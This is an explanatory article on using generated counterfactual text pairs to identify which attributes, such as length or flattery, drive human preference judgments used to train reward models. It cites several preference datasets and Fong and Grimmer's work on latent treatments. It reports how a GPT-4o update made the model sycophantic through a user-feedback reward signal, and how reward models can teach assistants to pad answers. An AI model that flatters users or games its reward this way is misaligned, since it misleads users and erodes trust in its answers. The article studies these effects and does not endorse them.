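# Can generated counterfactual pairs isolate what drives human preference judgments?

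## What does it mean for an attribute to drive a preference, and why can't ordinary preference data show it?

In research on AI assistants, a preference judgment is a reader's choice between two texts, or a reader's rating of one. Companies and universities collect many such judgments to rank language models and to train them. An attribute is any property of a text that a reader may respond to, such as its length, tone, structure or amount of technical vocabulary. An attribute drives a preference if changing only that attribute would change what readers choose.

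Ordinary preference data contains almost no pairs of responses that differ in only one attribute. Two responses to the same question usually differ in dozens of ways, and the person who picks one is reacting to all of them together. A counterfactual pair, which linguists call a "minimal pair," is two texts meant to be identical except for one attribute. Language models can now write such pairs easily by rewriting an existing text, and researchers then compare how readers judge the two versions.

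### From votes to a reward model

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced a public website where visitors type any question, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Other preference datasets come from paid participants. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses one called PRISM, for which crowdworkers wrote an opening prompt, received answers from up to four models and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

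Nobody can ask a person about every response that a model produces during training, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that learns from the recorded judgments to score responses as people would. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In the notation of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, the probability that a reader prefers response $y$ to response $y'$, given prompt $x$, is

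$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Two responses with equal reward each win half the time, and a lead of one unit gives a win rate of about 73%. In practice $r$ is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and training looks for the parameters that minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^{w}) - r_\theta(x,y^{\ell})\big)$$

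over all recorded choices, with $y^{w}$ the winning response and $y^{\ell}$ the losing one. Only differences in reward count, since adding the same amount to every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. For present purposes the important thing about this loss is how undemanding it is. It falls whenever the network finds something in the text that goes along with winning, whether that feature persuaded the readers or merely accompanied the one that did.

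Developers then train the assistant to produce high-reward responses. If the network rewards length where readers cared about accuracy, the assistant learns to pad. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree), and it began to withdraw the update three days later, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts. The company's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. According to the follow-up post, which Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the changes had weakened the company's primary reward signal. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a response, but not which of its attributes the user liked.

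### One text, two versions, and only one of them exists

Statisticians define a causal effect through potential outcomes: what would happen to one and the same unit with a treatment, and what would happen to it without. Here the unit is a response and the treatment is an attribute $W$, which the response either has ($W=1$) or lacks ($W=0$). Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, write $Y(1)$ for the version of a response with the attribute and $Y(0)$ for the version without it, the two being identical in every other respect. The average treatment effect is then

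$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

where $X$ is the prompt and $R$ the reward. With human readers, $R$ can be a rating or the chance of being chosen. In words, the ATE is the mean change in the outcome if someone switched the attribute on and all else stayed fixed. Taking the same average only over texts that already have the attribute gives the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), and taking it only over texts that lack it gives the effect on the untreated (ATU).

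For any response in a dataset, one of the two versions exists and the other does not. So analysts are tempted to average over the texts with the attribute, average over the texts without it, and subtract:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W=0]$$

This compares different texts, so the difference also includes the effect of any confounder, meaning anything that tends to accompany $W$ and independently influences readers' preferences. Reber and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which very negative responses also have more typos and sloppier formatting. A reward model that penalizes typos but does not respond to sentiment would then appear to reward positive sentiment.

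An invented example shows how large the error can get. Suppose readers compare each of 200 answers once with the same rival answer. They choose accurate answers over the rival 70% of the time and inaccurate ones 30% of the time, regardless of length. But most of the long answers are accurate, and most of the short ones are inaccurate.

| | Accurate | Inaccurate | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 56 wins out of 80 (70%) | 6 wins out of 20 (30%) | 62 wins out of 100 |
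| Short answers | 14 wins out of 20 (70%) | 24 wins out of 80 (30%) | 38 wins out of 100 |

In every column except the last, length makes no difference, and its ATE is zero. The last column still has a gap of 24 points in favour of long answers, which could be mistaken for a strong preference for length. A company that padded its answers because of that gap would gain nothing.

The ATT and the ATU differ if we change the example slightly. Suppose length now raises an accurate answer's chance of winning by 10 points and lowers an inaccurate answer's by 10 points. Most long answers are accurate, so the average effect of their length is +6 points. Most short answers are inaccurate, so the average effect of lengthening them would be −6 points. The ATE over all 200 answers is still zero. A developer deciding whether to trim long answers needs the ATT, while one considering expanding short answers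 needs the ATU, and neither should act on the ATE.

### What a regression can recover

Anyone who has the accuracy columns can find the right answer by comparing texts that are equally accurate. A regression does this for many attributes at once by estimating how the outcome varies with one attribute among texts that match on the others. Most of what researchers believe about the attributes people reward comes from such regressions.

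Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model behind the site's ranking. In simplified form, with answers from models A and B,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z\big), \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

where $\beta$ is a model's strength and $\gamma$ the weight on length. They included similar terms for headers, bold text and lists. Length turned out to dominate, and the ranking moved: GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The team described the analysis as observational and gave a good reason for doing so. A worked explanation can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and the regression had no term for the quality of an answer. In the invented example,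 this is the position of someone who has only the last column.

The natural next step is to measure more attributes. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, to score Chatbot Arena responses on 29 properties, then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to the votes. They interpreted each weight as the chance that a response wins when it is better on that property, all else equal. For freedom from severe errors, the figure was 62.86% with human voters and 76.19% with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but its interpretation of the weights is still common and deserves suspicion. The regression held equal only the other 28 properties, as scored by one language model, and assumed that each property acted independently. GPT-4-Turbo had also flagged the errors, so some of its apparent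 sensitivity to them as a judge may reflect consistency with its own annotations.

Even a perfect list of textual attributes would leave out who asked the question. In most preference data, the same user writes the prompt and judges the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a population of medical experts and laypeople in which the experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. Jargon then looks popular because it goes mostly to people who like it. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a follow-up to the style analysis, classified the tone of each response and found a result that probably has a similar cause. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but oddly, very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask a chatbot to roast them. Because those users both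 prompted the negative tone and wanted it, the 54% figure doesn't show how anyone else would react to it.

Attributes that nearly always occur together cause a different difficulty, because the data then has few texts with one and not the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored responses. They generated the preferences from a known rule, which gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness, and built training sets that varied the correlation between the two attributes. On new pairs with the same correlation as the training data, reward models correctly predicted between 67.6% and 69.3% of the choices, so a developer running the usual test would have noticed very little. On pairs where the correlation was negative, accuracy was 64.5% for the model trained on uncorrelated attributes, 59.7% for the one trained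 at a correlation of 0.6, and 57.8% for the one trained at 0.9. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63.

In a second experiment, they combined this problem with the one about users. Labellers judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, and at the extreme setting each group saw only prompts typical of its own objective. In that setting, all three kinds of reward model they tried scored just under 55% when the labeller's objective did not match the type of prompt.

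Results from PRISM have the same weaknesses. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) multiplied "reasoning" and "nuance" into one variable because they were too closely correlated to separate. In its regressions, responses with higher toxicity scores had better odds of being the top-rated answer in their conversation but received lower ratings on average. Both results can be true if toxic answers divide people, but a developer who saw only one regression would draw the opposite conclusion from someone who saw only the other.

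Chen and colleagues use a tighter design, comparing answers to the same prompt from the same participant and adjusting for which model wrote each one. A response one standard deviation longer than its competitors got 5.56 more rating points, while one with a standard deviation more refusal language got 2.14 fewer. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. Length may create that impression, or longer answers may really contain more facts, in which case it is odd to speak of the effect of length with the facts held fixed. Chen and colleagues report only associations, which seems right.

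The association between length and preference also varies across datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits annotators favour, gives verbosity a strength of 0.34 in a dataset called MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in general Chatbot Arena data. In the HUMAINE data discussed below, the association is slightly negative. One plausible explanation is that extra words help short answers but not long ones, and half of the PRISM responses had 57 words or fewer. Each of these numbers is an average over the texts and readers in a particular dataset.

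### Do people reward flattery?

Since the GPT-4o episode, sycophancy has been the attribute whose effect on preferences developers most want to know. Two large analyses from 2026 examine it, and both improve on a plain comparison of averages.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) note that agreeing with a user is often correct. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets: Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (crowdworkers pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request) and Community Alignment (annotators in five countries choose among four responses). They kept the interactions in which the user makes a claim. A language model then labelled the validity of each claim and placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, the model's judgment of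 whether a response agreed inappropriately matched the human majority 92% of the time. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, in percentage points | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Preferred response was more agreeable | 28.4% | 35.5% | 15.8% |
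| Preferred response was less agreeable | 19.8% | 24.9% | 14.3% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 51.8% | 39.6% | 69.8% |
| Number of pairs | 12,759 | 18,060 | 32,891 |

The gaps are positive and modest. Splitting them by whether the claim is valid works like the accuracy columns in the invented example. For valid factual claims, the gap was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF, +14.2 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. But readers who cared only about correctness would produce the same result, because the agreeable response to a valid claim is also the correct one. Invalid claims are a better test of whether readers prefer agreement itself, and for invalid moral or interpersonal claims the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

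Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weakens the simple story that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. That is fair as a statement about averages, but the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is large, and its cause is still unknown. The two responses in an Arena vote usually come from different models, so the one that validated a bad claim may also have been warmer, longer or better written. The three datasets also differ in who judges, what they read and what instructions they get, and any of these differences could explain why the effect changes sign between them.

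The other analysis is Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*. Prolific sells access to panels of survey participants and, according to its *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations* (2026), develops evaluations for AI laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in finding that ordinary people's judgments are worth having. In its HUMAINE project, participants talk to two anonymous models about a subject they choose and pick an overall winner. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) described the method and applied it to 28 models. The later *State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models, 23,707 people in the UK and US, and 50,769 decisive votes up to June 2026.

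A language model scored the conversations on 14 features, and Prolific estimated how each one changes the odds of winning, per standard deviation of advantage over the rival. It did so first on the pooled votes and then with an adjustment for the overall strength of the two models:

| Feature | Odds ratio, pooled | Odds ratio, adjusted for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 |
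| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In an otherwise even contest, an odds ratio of 1.33 means winning 57% of the time, and 1.12 means winning 53%. More than half of the apparent reward for sycophancy therefore came from differences between models rather than between responses. Prolific attributes this to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the direction of the change. If the pooled figure is larger, the more sycophantic models should be the ones that win more.

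The remaining 1.12 is about as good as correlational evidence on this question gets. The sycophancy scores were almost unrelated to the substance scores (a correlation of 0.04), and the estimate hardly changed when Prolific adjusted for substance. But the adjustment depends on how a language model scored substance, and it doesn't account for users who invite praise and enjoy receiving it.

The features also miss a good deal. Prolific's best predictors picked the winner in about 66% of cases. Its researchers had a language model explain people's choices, and the explanations sounded convincing. But when the researchers turned them into new features and scored those features blind, prediction got 1.4 points worse.

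### Changing the text instead of adjusting for it

The Chatbot Arena team ended its style analysis with plans for randomised trials of length and formatting, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call for "targeted interventions" in place of passively gathered data. Both would deliberately change an attribute and observe how readers respond.

A counterfactual pair changes one attribute of a single text and keeps the rest fixed. If we shorten one of the long, accurate answers from the invented example without changing its accuracy, both versions beat the rival 70% of the time, so the estimated effect of length is zero. The researcher doesn't have to record accuracy or even think of it, because whatever the two versions share cancels out. This is a major advantage over regression, where the analyst has to name every confounder in advance. If the researcher also randomly assigns who reads which version,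 that removes the link between what people ask for and what they read.

All of this depends on the rewrite changing only the target attribute. Reber and colleagues show an example in which GPT-4o had to make a negative film review positive. The reviewer says they are being kind by giving the film a 2 instead of a 1, then writes, "It was without a doubt the worst movie". GPT-4o changed only "worst" to "best", which made that sentence positive but left the review giving a 2 to a film it now calls the best.

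## What must a pair of texts hold fixed?

GPT-4o's edit of the film review failed because it changed only one adjective, while the review's sentiment also depended on its other adjectives and, even more, on its score. Most attributes that researchers want to study are similarly spread through a text. A drug trial can change the dose without changing the pill's colour, but making an answer more polite or more flattering requires changing words that also carry its other attributes.

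Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), call such an attribute a latent treatment, meaning one that a researcher can manipulate only indirectly, by changing the text. They are political scientists, and their examples are campaign advertisements, survey questions and tweets, but their argument does not depend on politics. Their paper probably gives the clearest account of what "identical except for one attribute" has to mean.

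### Coding an attribute

To study an attribute, researchers must decide which texts have it. Fong and Grimmer represent this decision as a codebook function $g$, which takes a text $t$ and returns 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if it is absent, so that $W = g(t)$. A trained classifier is such a function, and a research assistant following written instructions implicitly acts as one. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of political candidates' biographies. To study whether voters like lawyers, a researcher could search the biographies for the word "lawyer", or for a longer list that includes "attorney" and "law school". A different function could identify military service in the same biographies. A text can mention military service or omit it in many ways, so many texts share each value of $g$.

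The coding depends only on the text. If a reader takes a compliment as sarcasm, the answer still counts as flattering, but the estimated effect then means something different from what the researcher intended.

An earlier draft of the same work, Egami, Fong and colleagues' *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), states that there is "no single correct g", because different theories call for different codings. Some codings are still better than others. One property the draft recommends is fidelity between the label and the texts, which it describes as minimising the surprise of a person who goes from the label to the texts themselves. Such a person would be surprised to find that a study reporting the effect of "sycophancy" had coded only whether an answer opens with "Great question". Broad labels like this are tempting because they make the result sound more important.

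Researchers also tend to settle their coding by looking at the data, and Egami and colleagues show that this is risky. They imagine an experiment in which two of four people get a treatment, and each person would write about one topic if treated and another if not. In two of the six ways to choose the two people, the researcher sees only two topics, and in the other four the researcher sees four. The categories in a codebook built from these texts therefore depend on who happened to be treated, and it becomes unclear which effect the experiment is estimating. A more familiar danger is that a researcher keeps adjusting the definition of flattery until flattery seems to matter. To avoid both problems, Egami and colleagues propose settling the coding on one part of the data, half of it by default, and then applying it once to the rest. This makes the estimate less precise.

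### Four assumptions

Texts have other attributes besides the one under study. Fong and Grimmer suppose that a second function $h$, which the researcher does not know, returns everything else in the text that affects how people respond. If $B = h(t)$ stands for these other attributes, the reader's response depends on the words only through $W$ and $B$, and we can write it as $R(W,B)$. The average treatment effect is then

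$$\text{ATE} = \sum_{b} \big(\mathbb{E}[R(1,b)] - \mathbb{E}[R(0,b)]\big)\,P(B=b)$$

For each combination $b$ of the other attributes, this compares the average response with and without the target attribute, then weights the result by how common the combination is. The accuracy columns in the invented example about long answers show the same calculation, with accuracy as the only other attribute.

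A researcher who does not know $B$ cannot calculate this sum, but can still calculate the difference in means between texts with and without the attribute. Fong and Grimmer's Proposition 1 states that

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W=0] = \text{ATE}$$

if four assumptions hold:

1. Each reader's response depends only on the text that this reader receives.
2. Chance decides who reads which text, and every text has some chance of being read.
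3. Some set of other attributes exists that, together with the target attribute, fixes the average response to a text. Every combination of these other attributes also occurs both with and without the target attribute, so $0 < P(W=1 \mid B=b) < 1$ for every $b$.
4. Either the other attributes are statistically independent of the target attribute, or they have no effect on the average response.

The first assumption fails if a reader judges both versions of a text side by side, because the response to each then depends on the other. So the researcher has to treat the pair as a single stimulus. Fong and Grimmer avoided this in their experiment by showing each participant one text.

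An experimenter controls the second, which deals with the problem of medical experts who both ask for jargon and enjoy it, because these experts no longer choose what they read.

The second half of the third assumption is called overlap. In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) explain that overlap lets researchers compare otherwise similar texts with and without the attribute. If every flattering answer in a dataset were inaccurate, the dataset could not show how people respond to accurate flattery, however many answers it contained.

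The fourth assumption is the hardest to satisfy, and randomising the readers does not ensure it. It can't hold for every attribute that someone might define. For example, someone could define an attribute that four fifths of the flattering texts have and a fifth of the other texts have. This attribute is correlated with flattery, so it will appear to affect readers if flattery does. Fong and Grimmer use a case like this to argue that $B$ has to be a particular set of attributes that actually account for people's responses. A claim that two texts are identical except for one attribute therefore only makes sense relative to such a set. Two texts that differ in flattery will also differ in how often they use the letter "e", but this is not a problem if the frequency of "e" doesn't affect people's responses.

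In an earlier paper, *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora* (2016), Fong and Grimmer had reached the opposite conclusion, proving that randomly assigning texts to readers is enough to identify the effects of the texts' attributes. They applied the result to candidates' biographies from Wikipedia, and found a penalty for lawyers and a bonus for military service. But the proof assumed that the coded attributes captured everything in a text that affected the reader, so there was no $B$. When they later dropped that assumption, the conclusion no longer held. If biographies that mention military service also tend to sound more modest, randomly assigning them to readers leaves service and modesty just as correlated as before.

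### The campaign advertisements

A numerical example from Fong and Grimmer shows the size of the problem. A researcher wants to know whether negative campaign advertisements reduce turnout. Voters see the advertisements at random, but the advertisements also differ in whether they focus on policy, which the researcher has not recorded. Turnout among voters who see each kind is as follows.

| | No policy focus | Policy focus |
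|---|---|---|
| Not negative | 40% | 50% |
| Negative | 35% | 39% |
| Effect of negativity | −5 points | −11 points |

Whether the simple comparison works depends on how the two attributes occur together. Fong and Grimmer consider two sets of advertisements, with these shares of each kind:

| | Independent: no policy focus | Independent: policy focus | Confounded: no policy focus | Confounded: policy focus |
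|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not negative | 16% | 24% | 20% | 40% |
| Negative | 24% | 36% | 30% | 10% |

In the independent set, 60% of the negative advertisements focus on policy, and so do 60% of the others. The true effect is 0.4 × (−0.05) + 0.6 × (−0.11) = −0.086. Average turnout is 37.4% for people who saw a negative advertisement and 46.0% for people who did not. The difference in means is also −0.086, so the researcher gets the right answer without knowing about policy focus.

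In the confounded set, half of all advertisements focus on policy, so the true effect of negativity is −0.08. But only a quarter of the negative advertisements focus on policy, compared with two thirds of the rest. Turnout is 36.0% among voters shown negative advertisements and 46.7% among the others, a difference of −0.107. The researcher overstates the drop in turnout by a third, even though the experiment is properly randomised, because negative advertisements less often have the policy focus that raises turnout. Adding more voters would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

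The other half of the fourth assumption covers the case where policy focus has no effect. If turnout were then 40% without negativity and 35% with it, the difference in means would correctly be −0.05 in both sets.

Suppose someone rewrites every advertisement in the confounded set, removing the attack where there is one and adding one where there is none, and changes nothing else. Every advertisement, whether or not it focuses on policy, then appears once with an attack and once without. Policy focus is therefore equally common on both sides, and the difference in means is −0.08. The formal case for counterfactual pairs is a general point made in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025). If every text has exactly one edit, and the edit changes only the target attribute, then all the other attributes are independent of the target by construction.

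A writer who removes an attack from a text may fill the gap with policy. If that happens regularly, the off-target change brings back the correlation that the pairs were supposed to remove. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate texts that varied in chosen features. They found that naive estimates were still significantly biased, because a text mixes the treatment with everything else in it.

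### Two effects and the decisions that need them

−0.107 is the correct estimate of how turnout changes when people see negative advertisements, as campaigns actually write them, instead of non-negative ones. The researcher mistook it for the effect of negativity itself.

*Text-Transport* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2023) defines an attribute's natural effect as the effect of reading texts that have it, including the contribution of whatever usually comes with the attribute. The isolated effect is that of the attribute alone. To estimate the natural effect, it is enough to assign texts with and without the attribute to readers at random and take the difference in their average responses. Only the isolated effect requires Fong and Grimmer's fourth assumption.

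Tierney and colleagues show how the two are related. Let $B_1$ stand for the other attributes as they occur in texts that have the target attribute, and $B_0$ for the same attributes as they occur in texts that lack it. Adding and subtracting $R(1,B_0)$ gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(1,B_1) - R(0,B_0)]}_{\text{natural effect}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(1,B_1) - R(1,B_0)]}_{\text{through the other attributes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(1,B_0) - R(0,B_0)]}_{\text{through the attribute itself}}$$

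For the confounded advertisements, this gives −0.107 = −0.017 − 0.090. Negative advertisements are less likely to focus on policy, which lowers turnout by 1.7 points, and the negativity itself lowers it by the other 9.0.

The true effect was −0.08, however, not −0.09. Both figures hold policy focus fixed, but they average over different texts. The formula uses the mix found in advertisements without attacks, two thirds of which focus on policy, and negativity hurts policy advertisements most. Averaged over the negative advertisements, only a quarter of which focus on policy, the effect is −0.065. These are the ATU (−0.09) and the ATT (−0.065) again. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) define an isolated effect relative to a stated distribution of the rest of the text. Researchers who make counterfactual pairs choose that distribution when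 they choose their base texts, often without noticing. Even if every rewrite were perfect, removing attacks from negative advertisements would give −0.065, while adding attacks to advertisements without them would give −0.09.

Which effect matters depends on who will use the estimate. Tierney and colleagues contrast a social media company, which decides which posts to show, with an author working on a message. The company can't rewrite the posts, so it needs the natural effect and doesn't need to know why posts with a certain label hold people's attention. The author needs the isolated effect because they control each attribute separately.

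The developer of an AI assistant resembles the company when filtering finished responses by a label, and looks more like the author when trying to make the assistant write differently. The second comparison holds only if the assistant can change the attribute without changing others. If an instruction to stop flattering also makes the assistant curt, users experience both changes, and neither the natural effect nor the isolated effect of flattery predicts how they will react.

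Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael have argued for each effect. In their 2023 paper they preferred the natural effect, because optimism nearly always comes with positive emotion and the effect of optimism without it is hard to interpret. In their 2024 paper they pointed out that machine-written texts with factual errors may also be inflammatory, and that someone who knows only the joint effect can't tell which problem to fix. Both arguments seem right for their own examples. Writers can easily correct a fact without changing the tone, but optimism without positive emotion is rare enough that few decisions would depend on its effect.

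### Why nobody can hold the whole text fixed

Text has an advantage over most observational data, as Fong and Grimmer emphasise, because every possible confounder among its attributes is on the page. A possible shortcut is therefore to adjust for the entire text instead of listing the other attributes.

But two texts with the same words also have the same value of $W$. For example, two identical film reviews can't differ in sentiment. $P(W=1 \mid t)$ is therefore always 0 or 1, so overlap fails for every text, and we can't compare texts that have the same words but different values of $W$.

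Adjusting for a detailed summary of the text, such as the list of numbers that a language model uses to represent it, can fail in nearly the same way if the summary reveals whether the attribute is present. Neubrander and colleagues prove that if the best possible classifier using only the summary misjudges the attribute in a share $e$ of texts, then at most $e/\alpha$ of the texts can have a probability of containing the attribute, given the summary, between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. With an error rate of 2% and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is at most a fifth of the texts. For the rest, the summary nearly determines whether the attribute is present, so good comparisons are scarce. Lin and colleagues consider overlap a reasonable assumption because any summary leaves something out, though they also warn about near failures. The bound suggests that what a usable summary leaves out has to include the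 signs of the attribute itself.

A counterfactual pair gets around this by supplying the missing text. Overlap then depends on which texts can exist. For example, no response can both refuse a request and fully carry it out. For attributes that can occur only with the target attribute, or only without it, Fong and Grimmer offer two choices. The researcher can measure the extra attribute and adjust for it, which here would mean comparing refusals with other responses that fail to do what the user asked. Or the researcher can define refusal to include the failure to help.

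### Is added length part of flattery?

It is harder to decide whether to hold length fixed, because both long and short answers can be flattering or not. Suppose a base text has 150 words, and a rewrite adds 20 words at the start praising the user's question. The rewrite is more flattering but also longer, and length was associated with preference in most of the datasets in the previous section. The added length could be a confounder, or it could simply be part of the flattery.

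Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for consequences of the treatment. Their example is the tone of a negative advertisement. They argue that even if someone managed to deliver an attack in a positive tone, tone is a consequence of the type of advertisement and therefore part of the treatment. By the same reasoning, adding a compliment makes a text longer, so the researcher should treat the added length as part of the compliment and not adjust for it.

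The rule is of limited help because, in Fong and Grimmer's causal diagram, the text determines both the target attribute and the other attributes, with no arrow between them. For example, the words determine both a text's negativity and its angry tone, so the negativity doesn't cause the tone. "Consequence" does make sense when applied to a writer, who may decide to attack an opponent and end up sounding angry. But Fong and Grimmer explicitly define latent treatments by the text's content, not its author's intent. And a writer who decides to flatter need not produce a longer text, because they can always cut something else.

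Fong and Grimmer's analysis of Donald Trump's tweets shows how much this can change an estimate. The polling company YouGov had asked people to rate the tweets and rescaled the ratings to run from −200 to 200. Tweets that attacked the media or Hillary Clinton scored 45.2 points lower among Democrats and 18.9 points lower among Republicans. Fong and Grimmer worried that negative sentiment might explain these penalties, so they adjusted for it, and the penalties shrank to 33.8 and 15.3 points. But the negative sentiment of a hostile tweet looks as much like a consequence of the attack as the tone of a hostile advertisement does. If the rule applies, the larger figures should stand. Fong and Grimmer note that their substantive results are unchanged. The direction of the effects is the same, but adjusting for sentiment removes a quarter of the effect among Democrats.

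It seems better to start from the comparison someone wants to make. There are at least three ways to write the pair about the user's question. To see how they differ, suppose praise alone raises an answer's chance of winning by 3 points, any 20 extra words raise it by 1 point, and losing 20 words of substance lowers it by 4 points even if the length stays the same.

| Version with the compliment | Version without it | Effect |
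|---|---|---|
| Base text plus compliment | Base text | +4 |
| Base text plus compliment | Base text plus 20 words of neutral filler | +3 |
| Base text plus compliment, minus 20 words of substance | Base text | −1 |

Each of these three numbers suits a different purpose. A developer who plans to delete compliments and change nothing else needs the first, because users will also get a shorter answer. A psychologist who wants to know whether people respond to praise needs something like the second, although filler may irritate readers and so have its own effect. The third is for a developer whose answers have a fixed length, so that every compliment displaces something useful. A researcher who reports any of them simply as "the effect of flattery" commits the failure of fidelity that Egami and colleagues warn about. Added length is part of the treatment in the first comparison but would be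 an off-target change in the second, so the researcher has to say which comparison they mean before writing the texts.

### One text per condition

Political scientists wrote counterfactual pairs by hand long before language models could. In a vignette experiment, the researcher writes two versions of a short description of a situation, ideally identical except for one attribute, and gives each respondent one at random. Fong and Grimmer find two weaknesses in the usual design.

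One problem is aliasing, where another attribute changes whenever the target attribute does. Their example is an experiment by Valenzuela and Michelson on whether appeals to ethnic or community identity increase turnout. The text with the appeal also encouraged people to vote and reminded them of the month of the election, while the control text encouraged them to recycle. Any difference in turnout could come from the identity appeal, the encouragement or the reminder. Measuring the extra attributes afterwards would not separate their effects from the appeal's, because with only two texts they are perfectly correlated with it.

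The other weakness is that even a flawless pair gives the effect of the attribute only in that particular text. Applying the result to other texts requires a no-interaction assumption, which is that the effect does not depend on the rest of the text. In the advertising example, it does. A perfect pair built from a policy advertisement would give −0.11, and one built from an advertisement without policy would give −0.05. Neither matches the average of −0.08, and recruiting more voters would not fix this, because the number of texts stays the same.

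To find out how common these designs are, Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles that used text as a treatment and appeared in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019. They marked a design as aliased if an unmeasured attribute might confound the one of interest.

| Type of experiment | Articles | Possibly aliased | One text per condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 29 | 66% | 97% | 62% |
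| Field | 13 | 54% | 77% | 46% |
| Conjoint | 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Laboratory | 4 | 75% | 100% | 75% |

These percentages amount to 29 articles with possible aliasing and 47 with a single text per condition. All but one of the 51 articles studied latent treatments. Conjoint experiments, in which people judge profiles whose attributes the researcher varies at random, were the only group free of aliasing, but there were only five of them.

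Fong and Grimmer instead write many texts for each condition, an approach they tried in a study of American attitudes to the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. They tested whether learning that the United States had made a commitment to Hong Kong in a 1992 law would make people more willing to support the protesters. They collected six other arguments that politicians often made alongside this one in speeches in Congress, such as the bravery of the protesters or the threat that China poses to American security. A computer assembled each text from two or three of the seven arguments, chosen at random. The commitment argument alone had 100 versions, which differed in how they named the law, dated it and described what it protected. There were 555,660 possible texts in all. Each participant read one and rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the United States should help the protesters.

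The commitment argument raised agreement by 5.23 points (standard error 1.74) among 1,983 people in December 2019, and by 2.68 points (standard error 1.23) among 2,072 people in October 2020. None of the other six arguments had a detectable effect in either round.

Using many texts makes it easier to test alternative explanations. For example, texts about a 1992 law tend to mention dates from that period, which might raise agreement by recalling a time of American dominance or by making the commitment sound long-standing. Because some versions gave a date and others did not, Fong and Grimmer could check this without running a new experiment. Dates were more common in texts with the commitment argument. They were also associated with higher agreement, by 2.29 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second, but both estimates are uncertain, with standard errors of about 1.2. After adjusting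 for dates, Fong and Grimmer estimated the effect of the commitment argument at 4.74 points in the first round and 2.54 in the second, so dates explain little of it.

Length was a problem here too. In the first round, every text with three arguments included the commitment argument, so texts that mentioned the commitment were longer on average. Fong and Grimmer randomised the number of arguments separately in the second round, and the estimated effect of the commitment argument fell by about half. Chance could easily account for a drop of that size, and ten months of news had passed between the rounds. The other arguments also made texts longer but had no visible effect, which counts against length as the explanation.

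The same design would suit the question about flattery. A researcher could insert compliments of many lengths into base texts of many lengths, so that some flattering answers are shorter than some plain ones. The researcher could then estimate both the total effect of a compliment, including the effect of its extra words, and its effect at a given length.

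## What does a model's rewrite change besides its target?

Inserting a compliment into an answer leaves the rest of the text unchanged, but few attributes are that easy to add. Making an answer more concise, more formal or less hostile requires reworking most of its sentences, and researchers now often use a language model to do this. Any difference the rewrite introduces besides the intended one is an off-target change. These changes vary with the model, the attribute and how the researcher makes the pair.

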